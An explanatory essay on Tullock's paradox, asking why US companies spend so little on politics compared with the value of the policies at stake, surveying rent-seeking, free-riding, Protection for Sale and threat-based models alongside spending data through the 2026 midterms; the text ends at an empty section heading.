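# Why companies spend so little on politics, and what this means for the influence of AI firms

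## The puzzle and the rules of political money in the United States

Tullock's puzzle, also known as the Tullock paradox, is that political spending is tiny compared with the value of the policies it supposedly buys. The American economist Gordon Tullock raised it in 1972, and scholars still disagree about the answer. Companies may spend little because it gets them little, or because political favours cost little. The disagreement now matters for the artificial intelligence industry, whose companies and investors put large sums into the 2026 elections while lawmakers argued over how to regulate it.

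The standard example is sugar. In 1985 the House of Representatives voted 267 to 146 for an amendment to that year's farm bill that preserved the federal sugar subsidy. The economist Thomas Stratmann later estimated that without the sugar industry's campaign contributions, the amendment would have failed, 203 to 210. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, combined that estimate with one from the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, which valued the transfer from consumers to sugar producers and processors at $1.1 billion a year. They calculated that $192,000 of contributions bought more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for each dollar contributed.

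That number is less reliable than it looks. Stratmann supplied only the vote estimate, though the writer Tim Harford, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox*, credits him with the whole calculation. The auditors' figure covers 1989 to 1991, not the five years after the vote. The $192,000 equals 64 times $3,000, where 64 is the gap between the real tally and Stratmann's estimate, and $3,000 is the contribution that, by his estimate, made a yes vote almost certain. So the figure is probably the estimated cost of the switched votes, not a record of what the industry gave. *Campaign Contributions and House Voting on Sugar and Dairy Legislation* (Abler 1991) also found that buying votes was not an important part of the link between money and voting on these bills. Still, even a hundredth of the estimated return would be $260 on the dollar, more than any ordinary investment pays.

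### Tullock's three papers

To economists, a *rent* is income beyond what a competitive market would pay, which a firm gets from a government favour such as a subsidy or protection from competitors. *Rent seeking* means spending money or effort to get or keep a rent.

Until the 1960s, economists who tried to measure the harm from monopolies and tariffs kept finding hardly any. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in the American economy of the 1950s at around 0.1 percent of gross national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, a short biography. The estimates were small because economists counted only the benefit that customers lost when a protected firm raised its price and they stopped buying. Other customers kept buying and paid more, but economists treated the extra money as a transfer to the firm that left the country as a whole no poorer.

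In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), Tullock asked what firms would spend to get that transfer. He compared this spending to the costs of theft. A burglary only moves a television from one house to another, but burglars buy crowbars and householders buy locks, and this equipment mostly cancels out. Tariffs work the same way, since supporters and opponents both pay lobbyists. Tullock's idea predates the term "rent-seeking", which Makovi (2015), in *The Welfare Costs of Rent-Seeking*, credits to Anne Krueger in 1974.

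On the 1967 argument, as Makovi spells it out, a firm will spend up to the value of a favour multiplied by its chance of winning it. If ten firms have equal chances at a subsidy worth $100 million, each will spend up to $10 million, and together they will spend about $100 million, the whole value of the subsidy. Makovi objects to calling this spending a waste, since it is income to the lobbyists. He also cites an earlier critic, Pasour, who argued that nobody can know the value of the favour or the odds well enough to predict the total. But random errors should roughly even out across many contests, so spending should still land somewhere near the value of the favours.

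Political spending falls far short of the value of the favours at stake. Tullock pointed this out in 1972 in a two-page note, "The Purchase of Politicians". Campaign spending that year was about $200 million. As Ansolabehere and colleagues reconstruct the argument, donors earning a reasonable rate of return could have expected at most $250 million to $300 million back, while public spending and regulatory costs came to hundreds of billions of dollars. The earlier paper gives reason to expect ruinous spending on favours, which is hard to reconcile with the note's observation that hardly anyone is spending. In 1980 Tullock published "Efficient Rent-Seeking", a mathematical model of a contest for a single prize, which let economists calculate how much the rivals would spend.

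Cato Unbound (2013), an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, states the puzzle simply. If government favours are such a bargain, rational buyers should bid up the price until the bargain is gone, but they do not.

### The size of the gap

Thirty years after Tullock's note, the gap remained. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that candidates, parties and organisations raised and spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, a year in which the federal government spent $2 trillion. They then added up donations in particular industries from political committees, employees and, where the law allowed it, company treasuries.

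| Industry | Political giving, 2000 | Government money at stake | Dollars at stake per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in procurement contracts | about 10,000 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about 6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about 770 |
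| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |

The right-hand column divides one figure by the other, which exaggerates the puzzle in two ways. First, it counts the full value of procurement contracts, when only the excess over a competitive price is a favour. The Pentagon gets aircraft and ammunition for most of its $134 billion. Second, the giving column leaves out lobbying. *Corporate PAC Campaign Contributions in Perspective* points out that large companies spend far more on lobbying or on philanthropy than their committees give to candidates.

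The puzzle survives a rough correction, but it is much larger for some industries than for others. If only one percent of defence procurement was rent, and contractors spent ten times as much on lobbying as on elections, the stake falls to $1.34 billion and the outlay rises to about $145 million. That still leaves about nine dollars at stake for each dollar spent. For oil and gas, the same allowance for lobbying reduces the ratio from 50 to below 5. The oil and gas row also counts subsidies to the energy industry as a whole.

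### Why legal limits do not explain it

An obvious explanation for why companies spend so little on politics is that American law restricts them. Congress banned corporate contributions to candidates and parties early in the twentieth century, so a company that wants to support a candidate sets up a *political action committee*, or PAC. The PAC collects voluntary donations, almost entirely from the company's managers, and gives limited sums to candidates. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but it may not add its own money to the contributions. In 2000 a PAC could give a candidate up to $10,000 over a two-year election cycle.

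Ansolabehere and colleagues found that only 4 percent of PAC contributions to House and Senate candidates were at or near the legal limit, and that the average corporate PAC gift was about $1,400. If PACs had given the maximum to every candidate they already supported, their contributions would have been six times as large. If all 2,300 active corporate, union and trade PACs had given the maximum to each of the 420 or so incumbents seeking re-election, the total would have reached roughly $10 billion, forty times what they gave. Forty percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no PAC, even though each took in more than $3 billion a year and was almost certainly affected by government policy.

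A PAC can give only what managers choose to donate, so gifts far below the cap might reflect managers' reluctance to spend their own money rather than the firm's reluctance to spend its own. Two other facts remove most of this doubt. PACs spent around $300 million in 2000 on overhead and other activities that their sponsors could lawfully have paid for. Had the sponsors done so, the PACs would have had almost twice as much money for candidates. Companies could also, at the time, give political parties unlimited amounts from their treasuries, known as soft money. Even without a cap, corporations, unions and associations together put only about $380 million from their treasuries into soft money and their own campaigning, an eighth of the money in that election cycle.

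### The other channels

Individuals are the largest source of campaign funds. They supplied nearly $2.4 billion of the $3 billion in 2000, when about 21 million people gave an average of $115 each. The law also caps these gifts, and the limit in 2000 was $2,000 per candidate over the cycle. A 2002 statute raised some of the limits, tied them to inflation and restricted soft money. A company's executives can give as individuals as well as through its PAC, so tallies of an industry's giving usually include donations from its employees. Ansolabehere and colleagues think such tallies overstate the industry's effort, since an engineer at a defence firm may donate simply because they like a candidate.

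*Lobbying*, which is separate from campaign finance, means paid efforts to influence officials directly. No law limits how much can be spent on it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a lobbying firm to file a quarterly report for each client, naming its lobbyists, the issues, the agencies or houses of Congress it contacted, and its fee. Companies with their own lobbyists file similar reports. These reports cover only part of the work of influencing officials. They are also hard to total because some of the money is reported twice, once by the client and once by the firm it hired, as the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* explains.

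Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that people outside a campaign may spend as much as they like for or against a candidate, provided they do not coordinate with the candidate. In 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* extended that freedom to corporations and unions spending from their treasuries, and an appeals court soon allowed committees to pool unlimited donations for such spending. These committees, known as *super PACs*, may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A company could now give a super PAC $50 million from its own funds, although it still could not put any of those funds into its own PAC.

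Super PACs must name their donors, but some other groups, including many non-profit organisations and trade associations, do not have to. Political spending by these groups is called *dark money*. A dark-money group can also donate to a super PAC, which then discloses the group's name but not the group's own donors. Any count of a company's political spending is therefore a minimum.

### The totals today

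Lobbying spending set a record in 2025, the most recent full year of reports. Bloomberg Government put the total at about $5.3 billion, and another count came to just under $5.1 billion. Bloomberg Government also found that filings on domestic and foreign trade rose 42 percent from 2024. President Trump introduced new tariffs in 2025, so companies do appear to lobby more when the stakes rise.

Election spending has changed more. In 2000, PACs spent $20 million on campaigning independently of candidates. By early October 2018, outside groups had spent about $702 million on that year's midterms, and by the same point in 2022 they had spent more than $1 billion, according to OpenSecrets (2022), a non-profit that tracks political money. *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle* (McCreary, 2026) reports that the figure was close to $2 billion by early October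 2026, and that six groups had each spent over $60 million. Spending rose sharply in the last month. *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (Semblen, 2026), a tally of official filings, puts outside spending on House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, more than the $3.33 billion the candidates raised themselves. At least $1.03 billion of the outside spending came from 25 people.

Candidates had spent about $3.2 billion by late October, according to USAFacts' *How much are candidates spending for the 2026 midterm?* (2026). *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a larger figure, $12 billion, from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. That figure covers political advertising, including ads bought by candidates and outside groups, so adding it to the other totals would count some money twice. Much of the new money came from very rich donors and a few sources that included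 the AI and cryptocurrency industries, according to KLCC's public radio report *This year's midterms are the most expensive in U.S. history* (2026).

None of this has closed Tullock's gap. Candidates and outside groups spent about $7 billion on the 2026 congressional races, which is about 0.1 percent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government now spends each year. The ratio was 0.15 percent in 2000, though that was a presidential year and the count included the parties. Even with a full year of lobbying spending added, the 2026 ratio is below 0.2 percent.

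### Two readings of a small number

Whether a company should spend more on politics depends on its marginal return rather than its average return. The *average return* is the total gain from political spending divided by the total spent, and the *marginal return* is the gain from the last dollar. If G(s) is what a firm gains by spending s dollars, the average return is G(s)/s and the marginal return is the slope of G at s. A firm should keep spending until the next dollar would bring in no more than it would earn elsewhere, even if the average return is still high.

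The sugar vote shows how much the average return on political money can differ from the return on the last dollar. 413 members voted, so 207 votes were enough to win. If Stratmann's estimates are right, the industry would have had 203 votes without paying anything, and the four more it needed would have cost $12,000, at $3,000 each. It spent another $180,000 switching 60 more votes, which made no difference to the result. The average return was therefore 26,000 to one, while the return on the last $3,000 was zero. Nobody could have known the count beforehand, so giving somewhat more as insurance was surely sensible, but even an industry with such a high average return may have had no reason to increase its giving.

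Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that if returns were as high as the sugar case implies, existing donors would give more and new ones would rush in. The claim about existing donors treats the average return as if it were the return on the next dollar. The claim about new donors is harder to dismiss, because for a company that spends nothing, the next dollar is the first, and 40 percent of the Fortune 500 had not spent even that through a PAC. Either the first dollar earns little, or something else keeps these firms out. Perhaps other companies' spending already gets them what they want.

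There are two rival explanations. The first is that *money buys little*. A single contribution is a tiny share of what a national politician collects, and the politician may ignore it or lose the vote anyway. On this view, subsidies survive for other reasons, such as the voters in farm districts, and companies spend little because they have noticed that contributions achieve little. The second is that *influence is cheap*, meaning that money does move policy and officials grant favours for far less than they are worth. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, suggests that competition keeps the price down, because if one coalition of legislators asks too much, another will offer the same policy for less.

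Both explanations predict low spending, so spending totals cannot show which is right. If money buys little, the sugar subsidy would pass even without the contributions. If influence is cheap, the subsidy would fail by seven votes without them, which means that even a small political budget can raise what people pay for sugar.

The same interpretation need not hold for every policy. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that a market for favours might exist in certain niches. Cowen distinguishes policies by their visibility. In his view, voters have the dominant say over big programmes such as Social Security, and the puzzle is about the details of smaller policies.

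## Models in which firms spend little because spending gains them little

If political spending buys little, a company is right to spend little, because its next dollar would bring back less than a dollar. Economists have offered several reasons why the return might be so low. These reasons lead to different predictions about what happens when government decisions become more valuable or when an industry shrinks to a few large firms, so those two changes can help distinguish between them.

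### Tullock's contest

Tullock's 1980 model treats a political favour as a prize that one firm will win. Every firm spends money on winning it, and the losers do not get their money back. If firm i spends xᵢ, its chance of winning is

pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

where n is the number of firms and r measures how strongly money affects the odds. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and a firm that buys 60 percent of the tickets has a 60 percent chance. When r is close to zero, the firms have nearly equal chances even if one spends far more than another.

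Suppose the favour is worth V to each firm. A firm gains from spending more as long as an extra dollar raises pᵢV by more than a dollar. If every firm is spending the same amount x, an extra dollar raises a firm's chance by r(n − 1)/(n²x). Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to one dollar gives the equilibrium, the point at which no firm wants to change its spending:

x = r(n − 1)V/n²

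*Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) gives the same formula. If two firms compete for a favour worth $1 billion and r = 1, each spends $250 million, so together they spend half of what the favour is worth. With r = 0.02, each spends $5 million. The favour is then worth 100 times their combined spending, yet neither firm would gain by spending more. If one of them doubled its spending to $10 million, its chance of winning would rise from 50 percent to about 50.35 percent. That increase is worth about $3.5 million but costs another $5 million. The average return is high, but the last dollar each firm spends earns back only a dollar. Tullock made this point in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted 2001) against colleagues who assumed that firms would spend the whole value of a favour, objecting that average and marginal cost need not be the same.

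In Tullock's contest, spending doubles when the stakes double. This result depends on each unit of effort costing the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a contest with many entrants in which each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and spending rises as a share of the prize as the prize grows. Total spending in Tullock's contest falls when an industry loses firms, because each remaining firm has fewer rivals to outspend. With r = 1, ten firms together spend 90 percent of the prize, and two firms together spend 50 percent.

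The model does not explain why r should be 0.02. Anyone can reproduce any level of spending by picking a suitable r, so the model only replaces the question of why spending is low with the question of why r is low. The formula also gives implausible results when spending is near zero. A firm that spent a single dollar against a rival's $5 million would have a 42 percent chance of winning the billion, so every firm should spend something. Yet many of the largest companies had no PAC in 2000. Adding a cost of entry does not help much, since it would have to approach $500 million to deter a firm. A better solution is to change the formula so that a firm's first dollar raises its chance of winning only slightly.

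Spending in this contest can also be low when money strongly affects who wins. Suppose r stays at 1, but the favour is worth $1 billion to one firm and only $10 million to its single opponent. The opponent has little reason to spend, so the first firm doesn't need to spend much to beat it. Together they spend $9.9 million, and the first firm wins 99 percent of the time. An outsider who saw only the total could not tell whether money largely decides the outcome, as it does here, or barely affects it, as when r = 0.02.

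Other versions of the contest predict more spending. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), firms move in turn rather than all at once, and just a handful of them together spend almost as much as the prize is worth. Its main example is the raffle, though, and with only two firms the order of moves doesn't change the result.

If r is well above 1, the formula breaks down in a way that might explain low spending. With r = 3, our two firms would each have to spend $750 million and expect to lose $250 million. A firm that can stay out of the contest will sometimes do so, and if all of them do, nobody pursues the favour. The law professor Francesco Parisi argues in Cato Unbound's *The Political Advocacy Paradox* that this explains why companies spend so little and so erratically. It probably explains erratic spending better than low spending, because Parisi expects valuable favours to go unpursued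 occasionally, whereas firms would have to abandon nearly every contest to bring average spending down to 1 percent of the prizes.

At r = 0, money has no effect, so nobody should spend anything, and any giving that does occur must have another motive. Ansolabehere and colleagues suggest that donors treat contributions as consumption, giving because they like taking part in politics. If so, giving should follow donors' incomes more closely than the value of government favours.

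### Free-riding

Most policies help more than one firm. A tariff on steel raises the price for every domestic steelmaker, including those that paid nothing to get it, so each would rather leave the lobbying to the others. Economists call this free-riding. Mancur Olson highlighted it in 1965 as a problem for all interest groups, and Tullock later agreed that it "undoubtedly reduces the total amount of rent-seeking activity" (quoted in Hillman and Ursprung).

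Suppose that a policy worth $1 billion has some chance of passing without any spending, and that spending x raises this chance by 0.01 × ln(1 + x/$1 million), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first million dollars adds 0.7 percentage points, and each further million adds less. If one firm would receive the whole billion, the first dollar it spends raises its expected gain by $10. The firm stops spending at $9 million, where another dollar would add only $1. By then it has raised the chance by 2.3 percentage points, which is worth $23 million.

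If the same billion is split equally among ten firms, the firm that spends the first dollar gets back only $1, because the other $9 of benefit goes to the other nine. It would get back less from each later dollar. No firm therefore spends anything, although together they would be $14 million better off if they spent $9 million.

| Equal beneficiaries | Stake of each | Total spending | Rise in the policy's chance |
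|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 billion | $9 million | 2.3 points |
| 2 | $500 million | $4 million | 1.6 points |
| 5 | $200 million | $1 million | 0.7 points |
| 10 | $100 million | nothing | none |

So spending rises as an industry becomes more concentrated. The opposite happens in Tullock's contest, where the other firms are rivals for a prize rather than partners. Here, spending depends mostly on how much the largest beneficiary stands to gain. If one of the ten firms held half the stake, it would spend $4 million and the other nine would still spend nothing.

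Higher stakes also raise spending, sometimes abruptly. If the policy became worth $10 billion to the ten equal firms, their spending would rise from zero to $9 million.

Hillman and Ursprung model both free-riding within groups and rivalry between them. They show that when two groups compete in a raffle-style contest, total spending is v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the stakes of a single member on each side. If two industries of ten firms each fight over a $1 billion policy, each firm has $100 million at stake. The industries spend $50 million in total, a tenth of what two single firms would spend fighting over the same policy.

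Free-riding makes political spending pointless for an individual firm, but it also has a less comforting effect. When a policy's victims free-ride, producers face weak opposition and can win without spending much. The auditors estimated that the sugar programme cost each American a little over $4 a year, which is too little to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile.

Companies can get around the free-rider problem, which is the main reason to doubt that it explains much. They form trade associations, and a large company can lobby alone for a contract or a tax break that benefits only itself. Hillman and Ursprung point out that a group can reward members who contribute if it can divide the proceeds. They add that larger groups may spend more in total when each member finds additional effort increasingly burdensome, so Olson's claim that large groups do worse needs evidence. A defender of the explanation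 can answer that an association's members may still leave others to pay the dues, and that contributors cannot easily exclude anyone from the benefits of a tariff or a repealed rule.

But spending can be low even without free-riding. In the example above, a sole beneficiary still spends less than 1 percent of its stake, because money has so little effect. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) predicts low spending for a different reason, using a model with a single interest group for each law. The government chooses which groups to fight, conceding to some in advance and defeating the others, so few groups have much reason to spend. Groups spend more when the government becomes weak relative to the value of what they are contesting.

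### Protection for Sale

Tullock's contest leaves out the officials who hand over the prize. Grossman and Helpman's *Protection For Sale* (1992, published 1994) put them at the centre, with trade policy as the example. Each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute at every possible level of tariffs. The government then chooses the tariffs that maximise

contributions + a × public welfare

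Everyone's gains and losses count equally in public welfare, so transfers from consumers to producers cancel out. What remains is the loss from forgone purchases, which economists call the *deadweight loss*. The number a is therefore how many dollars of contributions the government wants before it will do a dollar's worth of damage to the public.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, write the tariff t that results as

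t/(1 + t) = (I − α)/(a + α) × z/e

Here I is 1 if the industry is organised and 0 if not, α is the share of the population that organised industries represent, z is domestic output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price. An organised industry gets more protection if it produces a lot compared with imports, since it has more to gain. It gets less if imports respond strongly to price, since the tariff then does more harm. Tariffs approach zero as a grows.

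To estimate a, Goldberg and Maggi looked at 107 American manufacturing industries in 1983. They measured the share of each industry's imports that faced quotas, anti-dumping duties or other barriers besides ordinary tariffs. The average was only 13 percent. All the industries had made PAC contributions, partly for reasons unrelated to trade, so Goldberg and Maggi counted an industry as organised only if its contributions passed a threshold. Makers of toys and musical instruments fell below it, while most machinery and chemical makers were above. (The paper prints the threshold as $100 million per industry. This is probably a slip in the units, since all PACs together gave only about $250 million in 2000.)

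They found that the government put a weight of 0.986 on public welfare and 0.014 on contributions. When they assumed that the barriers were two or three times as restrictive, the welfare weight fell slightly, to 0.984 and 0.981. Dividing the welfare weight by the contributions weight gives a value of a between about 50 and 70. Their 1997 working paper had given a range of 50 to 88. A politician with these priorities would do $1 million of net harm, but only for at least $50 million in contributions. The estimates ruled out a government that cares only about welfare.

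Such a government sells little protection, which supports the view that money buys little. But the industry still pays a large share of what it gains. Suppose each percentage point of tariff earns an industry $10 million, and the deadweight loss is $50,000 times the square of the tariff. If a is 70, the industry does best with a tariff of about 1.4 percent. This earns it $14 million, and the government needs at least $7 million to make up for the harm. If a were only 7, the best tariff would be about 14 percent, earning $143 million for a payment of at least $71 million. In both cases the industry pays at least half of what it gains. A higher welfare weight shrinks the favour and the payment in proportion, so it cannot produce a ratio close to the sugar estimate of 26,000 to one.

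Goldberg and Maggi did not test the payments. They inferred the weights from the pattern of protection and used contributions mainly to sort industries into organised and unorganised. They say that the model makes no simple prediction about how much industries contribute. Voss and Schopf (2017) show how much this can depend on details. Treating the deal as a negotiation gives the same policy as Grossman and Helpman's version, but the same payments only under particular assumptions about bargaining power and what happens if talks fail. The payment can fall below half if refusing would leave a politician worse off than before, for example because the industry threatens to fund an opponent. It can also fall if many politicians compete for one firm's support, an extreme case that Ansolabehere (2013) describes in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*

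The estimates also may not show that anyone is selling protection. They imply that lobbies represented 84 to 88 percent of the population, which is hard to believe, though the margin of error was wide. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated an economy in which organised industries received protection whenever their imports rose past a fixed threshold, without any bidding. The usual statistical method still gave results that fitted Grossman and Helpman's model. Ederington and Minier (2008) add that the extra assumptions behind such tests change what the model predicts. The best reply is that Goldberg and Maggi added unionisation, market concentration and other familiar variables, and none significantly improved the fit. That counts against some rival explanations, but not the one Imai and colleagues simulated.

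When the stakes rise for an organised industry because its output grows relative to imports, the model predicts more protection, and in the example above the industry's minimum payment grows in step with its gain. The model is less informative about concentration, because it takes as given which industries are organised. The economist Matilde Bombardini changed this by letting each firm decide whether to lobby and how much to give, which makes the sizes of firms within an industry matter. She presents evidence that industries whose firms differ more in size receive more protection. That fits the free-riding example, in which the largest beneficiary does the spending.

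### Diminishing marginal utility

A firm may care less about the second half of a prize than about the first. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, apply this idea to contests in which rivals divide a rent between them, as they might divide a subsidy budget. Tullock's formula now gives each firm's share rather than its chance of winning everything. A share of z dollars is worth v(z) to the firm, and v rises more slowly as z grows, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. If effort costs a dollar per dollar, total spending as a fraction of the rent Z is

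r × (n − 1)/n × v′(Z/n)

where v′(Z/n) is the value of one more dollar to a firm that already has an equal share. In Tullock's contest this value is always 1. Here it falls as the rent grows, so a large rent attracts proportionately less spending.

In the worked example, v(z) is proportional to z raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, firms spend only ten times as much for a rent 100 times as large. Concentration also lowers total spending, which falls by about three quarters when the number of firms drops from ten to two, compared with 44 percent in Tullock's contest.

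The figures for 2000 give this a little support. Defence contractors had well over 100 times as much government money at stake as dairy producers, and gave about ten times as much. But oil and gas companies had less than $2 billion at stake and gave more than either. Four industries are also too few to test this properly.

The same model predicts that contestants will spend more on small prizes than the prizes are worth in money. This fits laboratory experiments, where stakes are small and people usually spend more than standard theory predicts. In one experiment that Dickson and colleagues cite, they spent about 30 percent more.

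The assumption that each further gain is worth less than the last fits people better than companies. A shareholder with a diversified portfolio should value the second billion dollars of profit almost as much as the first, and if v is linear, the effect disappears. The assumption may still hold for companies for two reasons. First, managers decide how much to spend, and their own rewards may level off long before the company's profits do. Second, Dickson and colleagues point out that the first moves towards a contestant's preferred policy may help it much more than later ones. A company that has already blocked the worst version of a regulation may not pay much to remove the rest.

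### Voters as a restraint

Tullock's own favourite explanation was that voters punish favours they can see. Hillman and Ursprung retell his example of bus drivers. A government that wanted to reward them could raise their pay, but taxpayers would notice. Instead, it can increase demand for drivers by subsidising routes that hardly anyone uses. Suppose these routes cost $10 million a year, of which $2 million becomes extra income for drivers and the rest is spent on running nearly empty buses. People who want the jobs will compete for the $2 million, so anyone who compares their efforts with the $10 million public cost will overstate the gap fivefold. Tariffs also hide favours, because unlike subsidies they do not pass through the government budget.

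This explains why favours are worth less to companies than they cost the public, but not why anyone would spend only a small fraction of the $2 million. Hillman and Ursprung attribute the low spending to free-riding.

The economist Gary Becker gave a reason to doubt that such wasteful favours could last. Taxpayers lose more than a dollar for each dollar a wasteful programme delivers, so they should fight it harder than its beneficiaries fight for it, and only fairly efficient favours should survive. In reply, Hillman and Ursprung cite Toke Aidt, who showed that Becker's argument holds only if every group is organised and active. Taxpayers have good reason to stay passive, and many do not connect empty buses with drivers' incomes.

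Journalists and opponents should watch more closely when more is at stake, which makes favours harder to hide. Spending on quiet favours should therefore grow more slowly than their potential value. Concentrated gains probably also discourage spending, because voters can more easily spot a gain that goes to one famous company than one spread over thousands of drivers. Hillman and Ursprung don't formally derive either prediction. Their main evidence comes from comparing countries. Case studies describe far more open favour-seeking in autocracies, where rulers have less to fear from voters. They admit that the indirect measures of rent seeking are "limited and impressionistic".

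In Cato Unbound's *How Political Institutions Constrain the Power of Corporate Money in Politics*, the political scientist Raymond La Raja adds some restraints specific to the United States. Strong parties leave individual politicians less freedom to make deals. The press can do a company serious harm over what looks like an excessive contribution, which La Raja thinks is why most companies had not given to a super PAC. The Constitution also divides power among many officials, any of whom may be able to stop a proposal, so buying a new policy is expensive and blocking one is much cheaper. A company that wants a subsidy must win over a long series of officials, while a company that wants to avoid regulation may need only one.

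So voter accountability explains the price of new favours much better than the price of inaction. La Raja is not fully reassured either, because although studies of individual companies disagree about whether contributions get companies what they want, studies of donors as a group suggest that politicians listen to donors much more than to average Americans. La Raja concludes that the rich seem to be buying democracy "on the cheap".

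## Models in which a little money buys a lot

Companies can also influence politicians with money they never spend. A member of Congress may support a subsidy because the industry would otherwise fund their opponent. The industry then gets its subsidy without spending anything, so its influence doesn't appear in the spending records. Economists call this an *off-equilibrium threat*. The super PACs that cryptocurrency and AI companies fund may work partly this way. Threats are one of several reasons why influence might be cheap, but any such explanation also has to account for the many companies that don't buy influence.

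### A threat to fund the opponent

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model an election between two candidates. An interest group wants a favour that voters dislike, such as a tariff, and does not care who wins. Voters respond partly to the candidates' positions and partly to advertising. In the simplest version, the voter who decides the election chooses candidate 1 if

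b + ε − s₁ + s₂ + m₁ − m₂ > 0

where b is candidate 1's initial advantage, ε is luck, s₁ and s₂ are how far each candidate supports the favour, and m₁ and m₂ are what the group gives them. One unit of support costs a candidate as many votes as a dollar of advertising wins.

In this model, the group's offer to each candidate depends on what both candidates promise, whereas in earlier models it makes a separate deal with each. The group can therefore threaten to give the legal maximum to the opponent of any candidate who refuses.

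Suppose the maximum is $10,000 and the group offers the stronger candidate $2,000. If that candidate refuses, they lose the $2,000 and their opponent gets $10,000, a swing of $12,000. The candidate will therefore give as much support as a $12,000 gift would otherwise have bought. The weaker candidate gets no money but will still give $8,000 worth of support, because the group could otherwise raise its gift to the stronger candidate from $2,000 to $10,000.

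| Gift to the stronger candidate | Stronger candidate's support | Weaker candidate's support |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $500 | $10,500 | $9,500 |
| $2,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | nothing |

In every row the support adds up to $20,000, so a gift only moves support from the weaker candidate to the stronger one. Let P be the stronger candidate's chance of winning, and suppose each unit of support is worth θ dollars to the group if the candidate wins. The first dollar it gives then gains Pθ from the stronger candidate and loses (1 − P)θ from the weaker one, so giving pays only if

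(2P − 1)θ > 1

If θ is 10, the group gives money only if the stronger candidate has a better than 55 percent chance of winning. In closer races, both candidates support the group even though it gives nothing. Its average return is then infinite, but the next dollar it gave would bring in less than a dollar of benefit.

The group should also never fund both sides of a race, because giving $2,000 to one candidate and $1,000 to the other wins the same support as giving $1,000 to the first and nothing to the second.

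Chamon and Kaplan use the sugar industry to show how large the hidden threats to fund opponents could be. In the 1998 elections, the industry's 17 PACs gave House candidates $1.2 million. Eleven of the PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could have given $110,000 to the opponent of any House winner. Over 435 seats, those threats add up to $48 million, 40 times what the PACs gave. Chamon and Kaplan say that counting the threats lowers the ratio of favours to money from about 1,000 to one to about ten to one. But their figures imply about 40 to one, since the sugar programme was worth $1 billion a year to the industry and an election cycle lasts two years.

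This calculation counts the same reserves hundreds of times. The PACs held only $800,000 between them, enough to carry out the full threat in about seven races. The threat works only because each politician decides alone. If eight winners had defied the industry together, it could not have punished them all.

The threat to fund an opponent also works only if politicians believe it. Once a candidate has refused the group's request, funding the opponent costs the group money and wins it no extra support in that race. The model assumes that the group would carry out the threat anyway. A company that expects to deal with Congress for decades has a reason to, since punishing one politician warns the rest, but a company with a single request does not.

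### The evidence from House races

To test the model, Chamon and Kaplan used records of PAC contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990. If neither party received 75 percent or more of a PAC's money, they treated it as a special interest that wanted a favour from whoever won. They treated the other PACs as partisan groups that wanted a particular side to win. The table shows the average amount a candidate received, in 2010 dollars.

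| Type of PAC | Winners with over 60% of the vote | Candidates with 40–60% | Losers with under 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special interest | $182,000 | $133,000 | $3,000 |
| Partisan | $112,000 | $161,000 | $14,000 |

As the model predicts, special interests favoured safe winners and partisan groups favoured candidates in close races. Special interests also rarely funded both sides. Even in the 38 races where the winner got 51 percent or less, only 7.4 percent of their money went on gifts to opposing candidates that cancelled out. Models with separate deals predict an even split in such races, which would make that figure 100 percent.

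The model fits the data less well when contributions are totaled by race. Special interests put about $266,000 into the average close race and $185,000 into the average lopsided one, because in close races both candidates attracted donors. In the model, a group gives nothing when a race is close enough. Chamon and Kaplan can reconcile the model with the data by assuming that θ is very large, which shrinks the range of races in which giving is not worthwhile, and that some donors misjudged who would win.

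Other theories also explain why donors back one side and prefer safe winners. A lobbyist needs access only to the person who will hold the seat. Donors who help politicians they already agree with have no reason to help those politicians' opponents. Managers might give to be on good terms with the winner, even if their gifts achieve nothing. So the House data are evidence against models with separate deals, but they do not show that threats changed any policy.

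Chamon and Kaplan also describe how the tobacco industry reacted when Democrats supported laws and litigation against it in the 1990s. The Democrats' share of tobacco PAC contributions fell from 49 percent in 1990 to 21 percent in 1998, while the PACs' total giving rose almost fourfold. But the two main PACs, those of Philip Morris and RJR Nabisco, still gave mostly to safe winners, and money for a Republican who was going to win easily did nothing to unseat a Democrat somewhere else. The episode shows that an industry will shift its support away from a party that opposes it, a milder threat than the one in the model.

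### Why stricter limits could increase giving

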